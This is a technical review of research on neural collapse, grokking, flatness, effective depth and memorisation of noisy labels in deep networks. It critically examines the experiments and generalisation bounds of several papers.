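*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, by Ting Han and colleagues (2025), reports both kinds of experiment. To observe grokking, they trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001 and weight decay of 1.0. They held out half the data, trained for a million steps per run, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

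They measured clustering in the last-layer features of the training examples:

NCC = Σ_{c≠c'} (V_c + V_c') / (2 |μ_c − μ_c'|²),

where μ_c is the mean of class c and V_c is the spread of its features around that mean. This is the class-distance normalised variance (CDNV) of Galanti and colleagues, added up over all pairs of classes. In the printed formula, V_c is also a sum over the examples in the class, not an average. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, the result would be 450,000 times the average CDNV, so values from the two papers are not comparable.

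The NCC began to fall while the network was still memorising, and fell sharply when validation accuracy rose. The early fall shows only that some tightening of the training clusters is not enough for generalisation, though Han and colleagues take it as a sign that generalisation does not need collapse.

### Training a network not to cluster

The more direct test used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Han and colleagues trained it to minimise

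cross-entropy − λ · NCC,

which rewards the network for spreading out its classes and moving their means closer together. They set λ to 0.001 and trained for 250 epochs with SGD, without weight decay or data augmentation, again with three seeds.

Ordinary training reached about 78% test accuracy, and the penalty barely changed training or test accuracy. With the penalty, the NCC fell briefly and then rose for the rest of training. The angles between class means also drifted far from those of a simplex, whereas in ordinary training they stayed close. By this measure, a network can generalise just as well without tight training clusters.

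The result depends on a narrow range of penalty strengths. At λ = 0.0001 or below, the penalty had almost no effect on the NCC. At λ = 0.01, training became unstable, and training and test accuracy both dropped to about 10% around epoch 70. Training accuracy later recovered to nearly 100%, but test accuracy stayed below 60%. The instability could have harmed the network in other ways, so this run does not show that the network needed clusters.

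An accuracy of 78% is also low for CIFAR-10. When Han and colleagues added augmentation and adapted the ResNet-18 to small images, it reached 94%, but a penalty of λ = 0.001 no longer raised the NCC. The experiments therefore do not show whether a network can reach 94% without tight clusters.

### Spread that the classifier ignores

Some kinds of clustering can still occur when NCC is high. Suppose the features have two coordinates, with class A at (1, 10) and (1, −10) and class B at (−1, 10) and (−1, −10). The classifier uses only the first coordinate.

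The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and each feature vector lies 10 from its class mean. If we average the spread over examples, the pair contributes (100 + 100)/(2 × 4) = 25 to the NCC, which indicates very loose clusters. Yet all examples in a class have the same first coordinate and therefore the same scores. The covariance measure of collapse is exactly zero because it discards directions in which the class means do not differ.

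In the same way, the penalty can raise the NCC without raising the cross-entropy by spreading a ResNet-18's features in the 503 directions that do not affect its decisions on CIFAR-10. Moving the class means in these directions can also change the angles between the means. These runs had no weight decay, which would normally limit such changes because producing features that the classifier does not use requires extra weight.

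Han and colleagues do not report how tightly the scores clustered, so we can't tell how much of the extra spread affected the classifier. Their penalty suppressed clustering as measured by distances between whole feature vectors, but it may have left intact the clustering that the classifier's decisions depend on.

### Flatness as the alternative

Han and colleagues propose that generalisation depends on flatness instead. At a flat solution, small changes to the weights barely change the training loss. Relative flatness is the curvature of the training loss with respect to the last layer's weights, multiplied by the size of those weights so that rescaling the network does not change the value. Despite the measure's name, a low value means a flat solution.

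For cross-entropy, they use a simpler formula that gives each example the value

|W|² |h|² Σ_c p_c(1 − p_c),

where W contains the last layer's weights, h is the feature vector and p_c is the probability of class c. The sum is small when the network is confident. With two classes, it is 0.48 if the network gives one of them a probability of 0.6, but only about 0.02 at 0.99. In the arithmetic runs, relative flatness stayed high during memorisation and dropped sharply near the point where generalisation began.

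They also prove a link from collapse to flatness. Suppose the features have collapsed completely, the class means lie at distance M from the global mean, and each class's weight vector is a times its mean, measured from the global mean. The proof also assumes that no class mean is longer than M. Every training example then has the same gap between the score for its own class and the score for any other:

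g = aM²K/(K − 1).

From this gap they derive the bound

relative flatness ≤ a²K³M⁴ e^(−g) / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−g))².

As a increases, the exponential eventually shrinks faster than a² grows, so the bound tends to zero. For ten classes and M = 1, the bound is about 21 at a = 1, 184 at a = 3, 1.5 at a = 10 and below 0.0001 at a = 20. Collapse therefore leads to flatness only if training also makes the weights large enough. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly collapsed network can still be sharp. With weight decay, a may stop growing before the bound gets close to zero.

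The proof holds for any labels, so a network that collapses on random labels can also become flat without generalising. The theory of relative flatness deals with this by requiring the training features to represent the data distribution, which roughly means that new inputs must produce features like those of the training examples. Han and colleagues estimated how far the arithmetic networks were from meeting this condition. The estimated gap began to shrink as validation accuracy started to rise, and reached zero when accuracy reached 100%. The condition may therefore explain much of the generalisation, because a network should classify new inputs accurately if their features are like those of training examples with the same label.

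One experiment tested whether generalisation needs flatness by training networks with a penalty on flat solutions. On CIFAR-10, validation accuracy stayed around 60% with the penalty and rose to about 78% after it was removed at epoch 200. The learning rate was raised and weight decay was introduced at the same time, so removing the penalty may not explain the whole recovery.

Their other runs weaken the claim that flatness is necessary. With a penalty a tenth as strong, the relative flatness measure stayed high, meaning the network was sharp, but accuracy was only slightly below 78%. With the original penalty and a tighter limit on the size of the weights, the network was again sharp but reached about 75%. A network can apparently be much sharper than usual and lose only a few points of accuracy.

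### Variance over the whole population

Sakamoto and Sato (2025) give collapse a larger role in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*. They argue that grokking happens when within-class variance shrinks over the whole population, meaning all possible inputs from each class, not just those in the training set. Their bound on test error supports part of this argument if the class means are on the correct sides of the decision boundaries.

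They then explain why the variance might shrink late. For gradient descent on squared error with learning rate η and weight decay λ, they prove that the training loss becomes small after a number of steps proportional to 1/η. Their guarantee for the variance of the training features applies only after a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ), which can be far longer when λ is small.

The delay comes from the last two layers, whose weight matrices are U (second to last) and W (last). Weight decay multiplies the difference WᵀW − UUᵀ by about 1 − 2ηλ at each step. Once the difference is gone, U no longer produces features in directions that W ignores. If the network also gives every example in a class the same output, their features must be the same. With a learning rate η of 0.001 and weight decay λ of 0.01, the difference would take about 35,000 steps to halve.

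Sakamoto and Sato tested this account on a four-layer perceptron with 1,000 MNIST training images. They made the initial weights eight times larger than usual to produce grokking, and trained with AdamW. They measured clustering as the within-class variance of the training features, divided by the squared length of the longest feature vector. Across five seeds, this measure fell when test accuracy rose, not when the network first fit its training set. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. They found the same pattern on FashionMNIST.

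They compared the distances of training and unseen images from the decision boundary at two points in a run, for three pairs of digits, but did not track the population variance itself during training. After memorisation, the unseen images were widely spread, with many on the wrong side of the boundary. By step 100,000, they were more concentrated, and test accuracy was 88%.

Sakamoto and Sato prove a general bound on the gap between training variance and population variance. The bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples in the class, but it is too loose to explain this experiment. With about 100 images per digit and a 5% chance that the bound fails, one term in the proof is at least 2.3, while the rescaled variance cannot exceed 1. The evidence that clustering carried over to new images therefore comes from the plots.

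The proof about training time also covers random labels, so it predicts that training clusters slowly tighten even when test accuracy stays at chance. Shrinking training variance can therefore explain grokking only when the features of new examples also move towards the correct points.

The pattern also varied with the architecture. A convolutional network did not grok, because its training features were already well clustered when it first fit the data. In a small vision transformer, the measure and test accuracy followed different trends, and the ordinary variability ratio tracked accuracy better. Sakamoto and Sato attribute this to class means that were still too close together early in training.

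### Whether the two accounts conflict

Both papers measured clustering on training examples when they tracked it over time, but they used different formulas and different tasks.

| | Han and colleagues | Sakamoto and Sato |
|---|---|---|
| Task that produced grokking | Modular arithmetic | MNIST and FashionMNIST |
| Spread within classes divided by | Squared distance between class means | Squared length of the longest feature |
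| When the measure fell | From the memorisation phase onwards | As test accuracy rose |
| Theorem | Collapse on the training set can lead to flatness | Low population variance limits test error |

Sakamoto and Sato argue that the results are consistent. They think the NCC falls early because fitting the training set moves the class means apart, even if the spread around each mean stays the same. Their own measure is supposed to isolate the spread.

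A small example supports the first part of this argument but not all of the second. Suppose class A has features at 1.5 and −0.5 and class B at −1.5 and 0.5. The class means are 0.5 and −0.5, and each class has a variance of 1. If we shift class A up by 1 and class B down by 1, the means become 1.5 and −1.5. The variances are still 1, but the NCC for this pair, again using averages, falls from 1 to 0.11. The measure used by Sakamoto and Sato is less sensitive to separation, but it also falls, from 0.44 to 0.16, because the length of the longest feature grows from 1.5 to 2.5.

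It is still unknown whether separation explains the early fall in the arithmetic runs. Computing both measures on the same run would answer this, but Sakamoto and Sato left modular arithmetic out of their study because they consider it closer to predicting a number than to classification.

The theorems are consistent with the penalty experiment. Low population variance can be enough for low test error without being necessary, so a network with widely spread features may still classify new images correctly. The penalty experiment also measured spread only on the training set, while the error bound concerns new examples.

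In their proof of the error bound, Sakamoto and Sato first obtain a version that counts only variance in directions that affect the choice between two classes. They then replace this variance with the total variance, which is at least as large. If new examples follow the same pattern as the four points (±1, ±10), the simplified bound allows an error of 99%, while the earlier version gives zero. A network could therefore have a high NCC and still have the low variance that correct decisions require.

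Researchers disagree about whether collapse causes generalisation. Sakamoto and Sato hold that shrinking variance causes generalisation in grokking, while Han and colleagues regard collapse as a by-product of training. Neither team applied the penalty against clustering during a run that grokked. If the network still generalised at the usual point in training while its features stayed spread out, even in the directions that affect its decisions, Sakamoto and Sato's explanation would be hard to defend.

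### A signal computed from the scores

*Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, by Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), reuses the penalty to test another signal of generalisation. Magnitude potential measures how well a set of points X covers some point z. Each x in X first receives a weight w(x), chosen so that

Σ_x e^(−t·d(x, x')) w(x) = 1

for every x' in X, where d is distance and t sets the scale. The potential at z is the same sum with z in place of x'. It is near 1 when z is close to points in X and near 0 when z is far from all of them. Two points that almost coincide get a weight of about one half each, so a crowded cluster does not count for more than a lone point.

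The magnitude potential ratio divides the potential at z from its own class by the potential from the whole dataset, leaving out z itself if it is a training example. Torkamani and colleagues compute it from the class scores. Suppose all frogs have one set of scores and all trucks have another, 3 units away. At t = 1, a picture labelled "frog" that has the trucks' scores has a potential of e^(−3), or about 0.05, from its own class and 1 from the whole dataset. Its ratio is about 0.05, while a picture labelled "frog" that has the frogs' scores has a ratio of 1.

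A low ratio often marks an example that the network had to memorise. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, Torkamani and colleagues compared the ratio with published memorisation scores, which estimate how much more often networks classify an example correctly when they have trained on it. The rank correlation was −0.76 at the best scale, compared with 0.66 for the strongest simple alternative, the entropy of the predicted probabilities. They chose the scale mainly by trial and error, which may make the ratio look slightly better here than it would on a new dataset.

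They also trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 37. The average ratio for the training examples rose before validation accuracy did, although the size of the weights gave a slightly earlier signal. The scores of the training examples were therefore grouping by class before the network generalised, much as the features did in Han and colleagues' arithmetic runs.

To test whether the ratio depends on collapse, Torkamani and colleagues applied the same penalty to a ResNet-18, with λ = 0.001. The ratio hardly changed, so they conclude that it reflects generalisation whether or not a network collapses.

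That conclusion is too broad, because the penalty acts on the last-layer features, while the ratio is computed from the scores. For the points (±1, ±10), the NCC is 25, but all examples in a class have the same scores, so every ratio is 1. The ratio is also closely tied to clustering, since it tends to 1 for every training example as the scores of each class collapse to a point. If the penalised ResNet-18's scores stayed clustered while its features spread in directions that don't affect the scores, the two networks would have similar ratios for that reason alone. Ruling this out would require measuring the spread of the scores in both networks or applying the penalty to the scores.

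## Where in the network classes become separable

All the measures so far are taken at the top of the network, on the last-layer features or the class scores. Classes can be separated there whether the labels are right or wrong, but the lower layers may still differ between the two cases. Photographs of ships resemble each other, so a fairly early layer might group them. The network may need several more layers to move a ship mislabelled "frog" into the frog cluster, because it doesn't look like a frog. Galanti and Galanti (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a measurement called effective depth and used it to estimate test error.

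### Finding the effective depth

The calculation needs a trained network and its training set, but no further training. At the first layer, we compute the mean output for each class by averaging over all training images with that label. We then give each image the label of the nearest mean. The error is how often this label differs from the training label. We repeat this at each later layer. The effective depth is the first layer at which the error is no more than a chosen tolerance ε. If no layer meets the tolerance, the effective depth is infinite.

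Suppose the errors at five successive layers are 40%, 15%, 4%, 1.5% and 0.3%. The effective depth is then 4 at a tolerance of 2% and 5 at a tolerance of 0.5%.

Classes can be separable without collapsing, because the nearest-class-mean rule can classify every image correctly even when the clusters are wide. Effective depth therefore shows where the classes become separable, and the clusters may shrink towards points only in later layers.

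Galanti and Galanti trained networks of different depths with SGD for 500 epochs. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks of width 400 with at least eight hidden layers separated nearly all training images by class from the eighth layer upwards. Adding layers hardly moved this point. If each layer contributed equally to the separation, doubling the depth from 10 to 20 would move it from the eighth layer to the sixteenth. Extra depth also had little effect on where the classes separated on MNIST and FashionMNIST. From these experiments, they hypothesise that SGD favours networks that separate the classes in few layers, but they leave open the mathematical conditions under which this holds.

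### Training with wrong labels

Galanti and Galanti trained ten-layer networks of width 400 on CIFAR-10 with 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the labels replaced by random ones. The last hidden layer separated the training classes with or without corruption, but at every layer the nearest-class-mean rule fit clean training labels better than corrupted ones. At a tolerance of 2%, the effective depth was 5 with clean labels and 6 with 10% or 25% corruption. The layer numbering seems to start from zero, because the paper describes the sixth layer as meeting the tolerance with clean labels but not with corrupted ones.

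The difference was much larger on MNIST, where the networks had ten layers of width 50 and fit all their training labels when up to 10% of them were corrupted. At a tolerance of 1%, the effective depth was 5 with clean labels and 10 with 2% corruption.

The jump in effective depth from 5 to 10 shows where the network fits its wrong labels, but it might not appear at a slightly looser tolerance. If the replacement labels are drawn uniformly, one in ten is right by chance, so 2% corruption makes 1.8% of the MNIST labels wrong. A layer that grouped every image by its true class would have an error of 1.8%, which fails at a tolerance of 1% but passes at 2%. With the 2% tolerance, the effective depth might therefore stay close to 5.

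The same arithmetic makes the CIFAR-10 result more surprising. With 25% corruption, 22.5% of the labels are wrong. A layer with at most 2% error must have fitted at least 20.5 of those 22.5 percentage points, or 91% of the wrong labels. The wide network reached this error only one layer later than the network trained on clean labels. At least in a wide network, then, effective depth can increase only slightly even when the network memorises most of the wrong labels.

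Networks with other architectures, trained on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST with noisy labels, also tended to have greater effective depths as corruption increased. Galanti and Galanti expect the effective depth to equal the network's full depth when labels are fully random, and so independent of the images, but their experiments stop at 75% corruption.

They also applied the nearest-class-mean rule to test images. With noisy training labels, the rule tended to be more accurate at intermediate layers than the full network was. This fits the idea that much of the memorising happens in the later layers.

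### Comparing two depths to bound the error

An effective depth of 6 means little on its own, because effective depth varies with the width, the dataset and the tolerance. Galanti and Galanti therefore compare it with the depth that the same architecture would need to fit partly random labels. Kothapalli turns to this comparison in his review because the earlier bound based on the class-distance normalised variance (CDNV) doesn't explain collapse under random labels.

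We first split the training data into two halves, S₁ and S₂, then train a network on S₁ and find its effective depth d. Next, we guess the network's error p on new images and randomly change a fraction p of the labels in S₂ to get a corrupted half, S̃₂. Finally, we find d_min, the smallest number of layers with which some choice of weights could separate the classes in S₁ and S̃₂ together. The guess passes if d is smaller than d_min.

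Suppose the effective depth is 5, the guess is 10%, and the half-corrupted data would take 7 layers to fit. The network's error must then be close to 10% or lower. If it were 30%, the network's predictions on S₂ would be a set of labels with 30% mistakes that five layers can fit, so labels with only 10% mistakes should not need seven.

This argument needs two assumptions. One is that the network's mistakes on S₂ are uniform, which means that their number is the same for every random start, and that both the images it gets wrong and the wrong answers it gives are as good as random. The other is that fitting more wrong labels takes at least as many layers as fitting fewer. With these, the bound is

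expected test error ≤ P(d ≥ d_min) + (1 + α)p + δ₁ + δ₂.

The first term is the probability that the guess fails, taken over random splits and corruptions, with d averaged over random starts. δ₁ and δ₂ allow for failures of the first and second assumptions. The margin α, between 0 and 1, makes the second assumption easier to satisfy, because it then only compares a corruption of p with corruptions of at least (1 + α)p.

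### The estimates

Nobody can calculate d_min exactly for a realistic network, so Galanti and Galanti estimate it by training. They make five splits of the data and corrupt each in three ways, which gives 15 comparisons. For each split, they average the effective depth over five random starts. They then train five networks on the combined data, each with that average number of layers below the final classifier. If the best of the five separates the classes within a tolerance of 0.5%, they reject the guess that d_min is greater than the average effective depth.

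For a ten-layer MNIST network with a test error of 0.0075, the reported bound was 0.1. On CIFAR-10, where the error was about 0.27, the bounds ranged from 0.53 to 0.72. Older bounds based on the size of the weights are far higher. The lowest of the five computed for the MNIST network was about 3,900, although an error rate can never exceed 1. The older bounds also generally grew with depth, while the new one stayed at 0.1 for MNIST networks of 10, 12 and 15 layers.

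However, the reported values leave out part of the formula. Galanti and Galanti say they set α to 1 and treat δ₁ and δ₂ as negligible, which makes the second term 2p, but they add only p. The table shows the effect of correcting this. The number of failed guesses is the reported bound minus p.

| Network | Test error | Guess p | Failed guesses | Reported bound | Bound with 2p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
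| MNIST, 10 layers | 0.0075 | 0.1 | 0 of 15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| FashionMNIST, 10 layers | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0 of 15 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 layers | 0.27 | 0.4 | 4 of 15 | 0.66 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 layers | 0.26 | 0.4 | 2 of 15 | 0.53 | 0.93 |

Random guessing has an error of 0.9 on ten classes, so neither corrected CIFAR-10 bound guarantees anything useful. A smaller α would bring the second term closer to p but make ignoring δ₂ harder to justify.

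Fifteen comparisons are also too few to estimate a probability precisely. Galanti and Galanti prove that allowing for this adds √(log(2/δ)/(2k)) to the bound, where k is the number of independent comparisons and δ is the chance that the result fails. The reported figures omit this term too. For δ = 0.05, it is about 0.35 even if we treat all 15 comparisons as independent, which would raise the MNIST bound from 0.20 to 0.55.

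The guess p also has a large effect on the bound. For the MNIST network, a guess of 0.05 failed every time and gave a bound of 1.05. A guess of 0.075 gave 0.475, and a guess of 0.1 gave 0.1. The lowest reported bound is 13 times the true error because lower guesses failed. Choosing the best result after trying several guesses requires a further correction.

Estimating d_min by training can make the upper bound too low, which is a serious fault. If a network with few enough layers could fit the corrupted data but SGD fails to find the right weights in five attempts, the guess passes when it should fail.

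Using wide networks could make the comparison uninformative. Zhang and colleagues fit every random label in CIFAR-10 with three hidden layers of 512 units. If an architecture can separate corrupted labels in three layers, a network trained on correct labels must have an effective depth of 1 or 2 for any guess to pass. The bound estimates used convolutional networks of width 50 or 100, while the main CIFAR-10 experiments used a width of 400.

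### Why uniform mistakes are a strong assumption

A network's own mistakes follow patterns. It may confuse cats with dogs far more often than with trucks, and the images it gets wrong may share a dark background. Most importantly, its existing layers can, by definition, produce the answers it gives. Random wrong labels are usually harder to fit, so a network's inability to fit them is only weak evidence of how many mistakes of its own it makes.

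If all the labels in S₁ and S₂ are random and the network has just enough layers to fit those in S₁, it probably can't fit twice as many, so a guess of p = 0.1 passes. With δ₁ and δ₂ set to zero, the procedure then gives a bound of at most 0.2 for a network whose true error is 0.9. The theorem still holds, because δ₁ would be large in this case. But the bound can rule out memorisation only if someone first checks that the mistakes are close to uniform, and the published estimates assume that they are.

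The proof also seems to have a gap. By the definition of effective depth, layer d separates S₁, but the proof also requires layer d to reproduce the full network's answers on S₂, which does not follow. The noisy-label experiments showed that the nearest-class-mean rule at an intermediate layer can give different answers from the full network. Using that rule's error in place of the full network's error would narrow the gap.

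The later journal version, *Comparative Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul, 2023), keeps the main claims. It again reports that effective depth rises with the proportion of random labels, and it describes the bound as giving "non-vacuous predictions of test performance". The CIFAR-10 figures from 2022 do not support that description once the second term is 2p. The finding about effective depth is better supported and doesn't depend on the bound.

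### Progressive collapse in larger networks

Tracking the spread of the features through all the layers gives more detail than effective depth, which is a single number. He and Su reported in 2023 that each layer shrinks the spread within classes, relative to the gaps between them, by about the same factor. If that factor were one half, ten layers would shrink it 1,024 times. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *Are all layers created equal*, tested whether this holds for larger models. They computed the CDNV, summed over all pairs of classes, after each block of several ResNets and Swin Transformers (image networks built on attention). They also trained a linear classifier on the features from each block to see how well those features classify test images.

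Clusters tightened from block to block, but unevenly. In ResNets with 50 or more layers, trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, the spread fell in the early blocks, stayed nearly level through the middle and fell again near the end. A ResNet18 had no plateau. In VGG networks, which are shallower and have no shortcut connections between layers, the spread fell by a nearly constant factor from block to block.

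Making a ResNet deeper mostly lengthened the plateau. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 94.72% with 18 layers, 95.55% with 50 and 95.58% with both 101 and 152. Zhou and colleagues conclude that many middle layers are redundant. Galanti and Galanti also conclude that extra depth adds little, but they place the redundant layers at the top of the network. Both can be right, since the last layers may keep tightening clusters that the nearest-class-mean rule could already separate.

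To study label noise, Zhou and colleagues used CIFAR-10 with some labels shuffled, and CIFAR-10N, a version in which people mislabelled 9%, 17% or 40% of the images. The clusters were looser at every stage when there was more noise. They define each layer's memorisation ratio as the CDNV on the clean data divided by the CDNV on the noisy data.

A small example shows how to read the ratio when both measurements use the same images. Suppose a quarter of the labels in each of two classes are swapped, and a layer puts correctly labelled images at 1 for one class and −1 for the other. If it places the mislabelled images by their true class, the clean CDNV is 0 and the noisy one is 0.75, so the ratio is 0. If it places them by their wrong label, the clean CDNV is 0.75 and the noisy one is 0, so the ratio is infinite. If it puts them at 0, halfway between the classes, both values are 0.083 and the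 ratio is 1. A ratio above 1 therefore means the mislabelled images have moved more than halfway towards their wrong class.

In ResNets, the ratio rose from layer to layer and passed 1 in the last few. Linear classifiers trained on the early blocks had similar accuracy on clean test images at all noise levels, but accuracy differed more between noise levels in later blocks. With more noise, accuracy began to decline at an earlier block. Like the effective-depth results, this suggests that networks fit wrong labels mostly in their later layers and leave the early ones largely unharmed.

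The ratio would be harder to interpret if the clean data contained different images from the noisy training set. New images usually form looser clusters than training images, so the ratio could exceed 1 even if no labels were wrong. The accuracy of the linear classifiers does not have this problem.

In Swin Transformers, the ratio stayed below 1 in every layer. Deeper Swin Transformers had lower ratios, whereas deeper ResNets had higher ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, but they trained the ResNets with SGD and the Swin Transformers with AdamW, and Zhao and colleagues found that AdamW alone can limit collapse. A ratio below 1 in the last layer could also mean that the transformers had fitted fewer of their wrong labels. When the images were noisy and the labels were right, the pattern reversed and deeper Swin Transformers had higher ratios, so the transformers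 were not more robust in general.

### Random labels as a probe

Random labels can also be used to probe a network trained on true labels. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) assign each training image a fixed, random second label. They attach a small classifier, or head, to a chosen layer and train it to predict the random label from that layer's output. Training the head doesn't change the layers below, so it doesn't affect how the network learns its normal task. Since the random label has nothing to do with the image, the head can succeed only if the layer's output lets it tell individual images apart.

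They tested this on a vision transformer with 12 blocks trained on ImageNet, using 100,000 different random labels. A head on the first block's features predicted almost none of these labels. Accuracy rose with depth, and a head on the final features reached about 70% by the end of training. This last accuracy began to rise slightly before training and test accuracy separated, at around epoch 20.

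This result also shows that the features were far from exact collapse. ImageNet has about 1,281 training images per class. If all the images in a class had the same features, the head would have to give them all the same label. With 100,000 possible labels, the most common one in a class would usually belong to just two images, so the head would be right about 0.16% of the time. The network's training accuracy levelled off at about 93%, so it had not entered the terminal phase in which collapse normally develops.

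Accuracy is near zero after the first block, but the block's output still contains all the information about the image that later layers use, because they compute their outputs from it. The head is a single linear layer, so its accuracy measures how easily a linear classifier can use that information. Becker and colleagues found that a head with a hidden layer could recover many more random labels from the same kind of features.

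The head's low accuracy early in training could mean that the network had not yet memorised many images, or only that the head had not trained for long enough. To find out which, Becker and colleagues froze copies of the network saved after each epoch and trained a new head from scratch on each one. Accuracy was still low for the early epochs, and a head trained on the untrained network's features failed to learn the labels. Training the network therefore makes individual images easier to tell apart. A network that had learned rich, reusable features might make new images just as easy to tell apart, so this result does not by itself show memorisation. Fitting heads to the frozen features of held-out images would test this. If those heads were equally accurate, the accuracy would reflect detail in the features rather than memory of the training set.

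Becker and colleagues then added a penalty that trains the network to make the random labels unpredictable. On ImageNet, this raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, a convolutional network and a vision transformer both kept their nearly perfect training accuracy but did worse on test images. The researchers suggest that a network with few examples of a class benefits from remembering unusual ones. This fits their finding that the penalty helped on ImageNet only when they trained on a large part of the dataset.

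Results with the penalty also show why measuring only one layer is risky. When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty to the last block alone, random-label accuracy fell in that block and the two before it, but rose in blocks 2 to 6. The ability to predict the true class also moved to earlier blocks. Class separability and memorisation can therefore both move earlier, so a small effective depth does not necessarily mean that a network has memorised less. Applying the penalty to all 12 blocks lowered random-label accuracy throughout but did not improve test accuracy.

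### Correlations between units

The topological measure that rose while the ordinary measure of collapse fell is based on correlations between units. *Topological Neural Collapse* treats the units in a layer as points in a graph and links each pair by the strength of their correlation across the images of one class. As a rising threshold removes the weaker links, the graph breaks into pieces, and the thresholds at which it breaks form a list of numbers for the class. To measure variation within a class, the method randomly splits the images of that class in half and compares the lists from the two halves.

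Correlation doesn't depend on scale, which may explain why this variation can grow as clusters tighten. If every feature moved ten times closer to its class mean, the variability ratio would fall a hundredfold but the correlations would stay the same. The growth became stronger with depth, starting at the third of six hidden layers on three datasets and at the fourth on CIFAR-100.

Some of the effect comes from units that output zero for every image in a class. By the end of training, such units made up 24% to 56% of the last hidden layer for an average class, depending on the dataset. Their correlations are undefined, and the method sets them to zero. The differences between classes then largely reflect how many of these units each class has. Removing most of them weakened the pattern but did not remove it entirely.

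*Topological Neural Collapse* reports no results for networks trained on random labels. It groups images at random, regardless of class, only to estimate how much two graphs differ by chance, and the networks in that test were trained on true labels. It is therefore still unknown whether the measure can be used to distinguish memorised labels from learned ones.

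## Training sets with some wrong labels

If only some of the training labels are wrong, we can compare learned and memorised labels within a single network. We can't do this with a network trained entirely on random labels, because it has no rule to learn. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the network can still learn what ships look like, and we can see where it places new photographs of ships in feature space. A training photograph of a ship with the label "frog" may end up near the ships, near the frogs or in between. Its distance from the new ships shows how far training has moved it to fit the wrong label.

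### Measuring memorisation and spread together

Nguyen and colleagues used this distance to study how memorising wrong labels affects new images. With probability η, they replaced each training label with one drawn at random from all the classes. The new label can be right by chance, so with two classes, η = 0.4 makes only about 20% of the labels wrong. They define memorisation as

mem = Σ |h_i − m*_i|.

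The sum runs over the training examples with redrawn labels. Here h_i is the feature vector of example i, and m*_i is the mean feature vector of test images from its true class. Their plots show an average instead of the sum. They call the spread of the test features "dilation" and plot it as the square root of the covariance measure of collapse.

The experiments used perceptrons with nine hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained for 200 epochs on two classes each from MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with η between 0.025 and 0.4. The last layer had only two features. The experiments compared four losses, including cross-entropy and label smoothing, which trains the network towards probabilities slightly below 1.

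On MNIST, Nguyen and colleagues plot dilation values from roughly 0.1 to 0.6 and test accuracies from nearly 100% to about 85% across all losses and noise levels. On CIFAR-10, dilation ranges from about 0.45 to 0.7 and accuracy from about 90% to 84%. With two classes, a dilation of 0.6 means that the standard deviation along the line between the class means is 42% of the distance between them. If the features were normally distributed, about 12% of the images would be on the wrong side of the midpoint. Dilation and test error therefore measure much the same thing here.

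For cross-entropy and label smoothing, dilation rose almost linearly with memorisation, as long as memorisation was not too large. More label noise increases both, so a correlation alone would be weak evidence that memorisation causes dilation. However, the two losses gave different amounts of memorisation at the same noise level and still followed the same line. This suggests that dilation depends on how much the network memorises, not just on how many labels are wrong. Squared error and the fourth loss, label relaxation, followed different lines.

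The pattern was similar but less exact with three, five or ten classes. It also appeared when Nguyen and colleagues split off a random part of each class and gave it its own new label, so that the network had to separate images with no systematic difference.

### A model in which memorising has a cost

In the unconstrained features model, a mislabelled example can move to the point for its given label without affecting any other example. Nguyen and colleagues penalise this move to represent a network with limited expressive power.

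Their model has two classes, whose means m_1 and m_2 are a distance D apart. Correctly labelled examples are spread around these means with standard deviation r. Mislabelled examples that belong to class 2 but have the label of class 1 all sit at a point u. The model requires

η |m_2 − u| ≤ C r / D,

and the same for mislabelled examples from class 1. The left side is the amount of memorisation, and r/D is the relative spread. The constant C is larger for a network that can memorise more with the same spread.

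If r is zero, u must equal m_2, so the mislabelled examples stay with their true class. For them to reach m_1, r must be at least ηD²/C. Training minimises the loss on the correctly labelled examples, averaged over their spread, plus η times the loss on the mislabelled ones. The first term is lowest when r is zero, but the second falls as u approaches m_1.

A rough calculation shows where the balance lies. Let t be the fraction of the distance from m_2 to m_1 that the mislabelled examples have moved. The required r is proportional to ηt, and a small spread raises the loss on correctly labelled examples in proportion to r², so that loss increases by about bη²t² for some constant b. Stopping short of m_1 adds about aη(1 − t)² to the loss on the mislabelled ones. The sum is smallest at

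t = a/(a + bη).

If a and b are equal, the mislabelled examples move 97% of the way to the cluster for their given label at η = 0.03, but only 71% at η = 0.4. The model therefore predicts that a small number of mislabelled examples will almost join that cluster, even with limited expressive power.

The model assumes the link between memorisation and spread instead of deriving it from a network. It also leaves out memorisation of correctly labelled examples, a limitation Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. A network could memorise those too, and its training clusters could then tighten again, even to full collapse, while its features for new images stayed dilated.

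### Why label smoothing gives less spread

With two classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, label smoothing trains the network to give the labelled class a probability of 0.95 instead of 1. With ordinary cross-entropy, only the penalties on weights and features limit the gap between the two class scores. The smoothed loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, and rises beyond that. The class means therefore end up closer together than with ordinary cross-entropy, if the smoothing is strong enough compared with the penalties.

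When the noise level η is low, mislabelled examples move almost all the way under both cross-entropy and label smoothing, so the relative spread r/D is about ηD/C. Suppose C is 4, η is 0.03, and D is 4 with cross-entropy but 3 with label smoothing. The relative spread is then about 0.03 with cross-entropy and 0.022 with label smoothing. Nguyen and colleagues prove that label smoothing gives the smaller relative spread when η is low enough. With these numbers, their proof applies for η up to about 0.03, far below the highest noise levels in their experiments.

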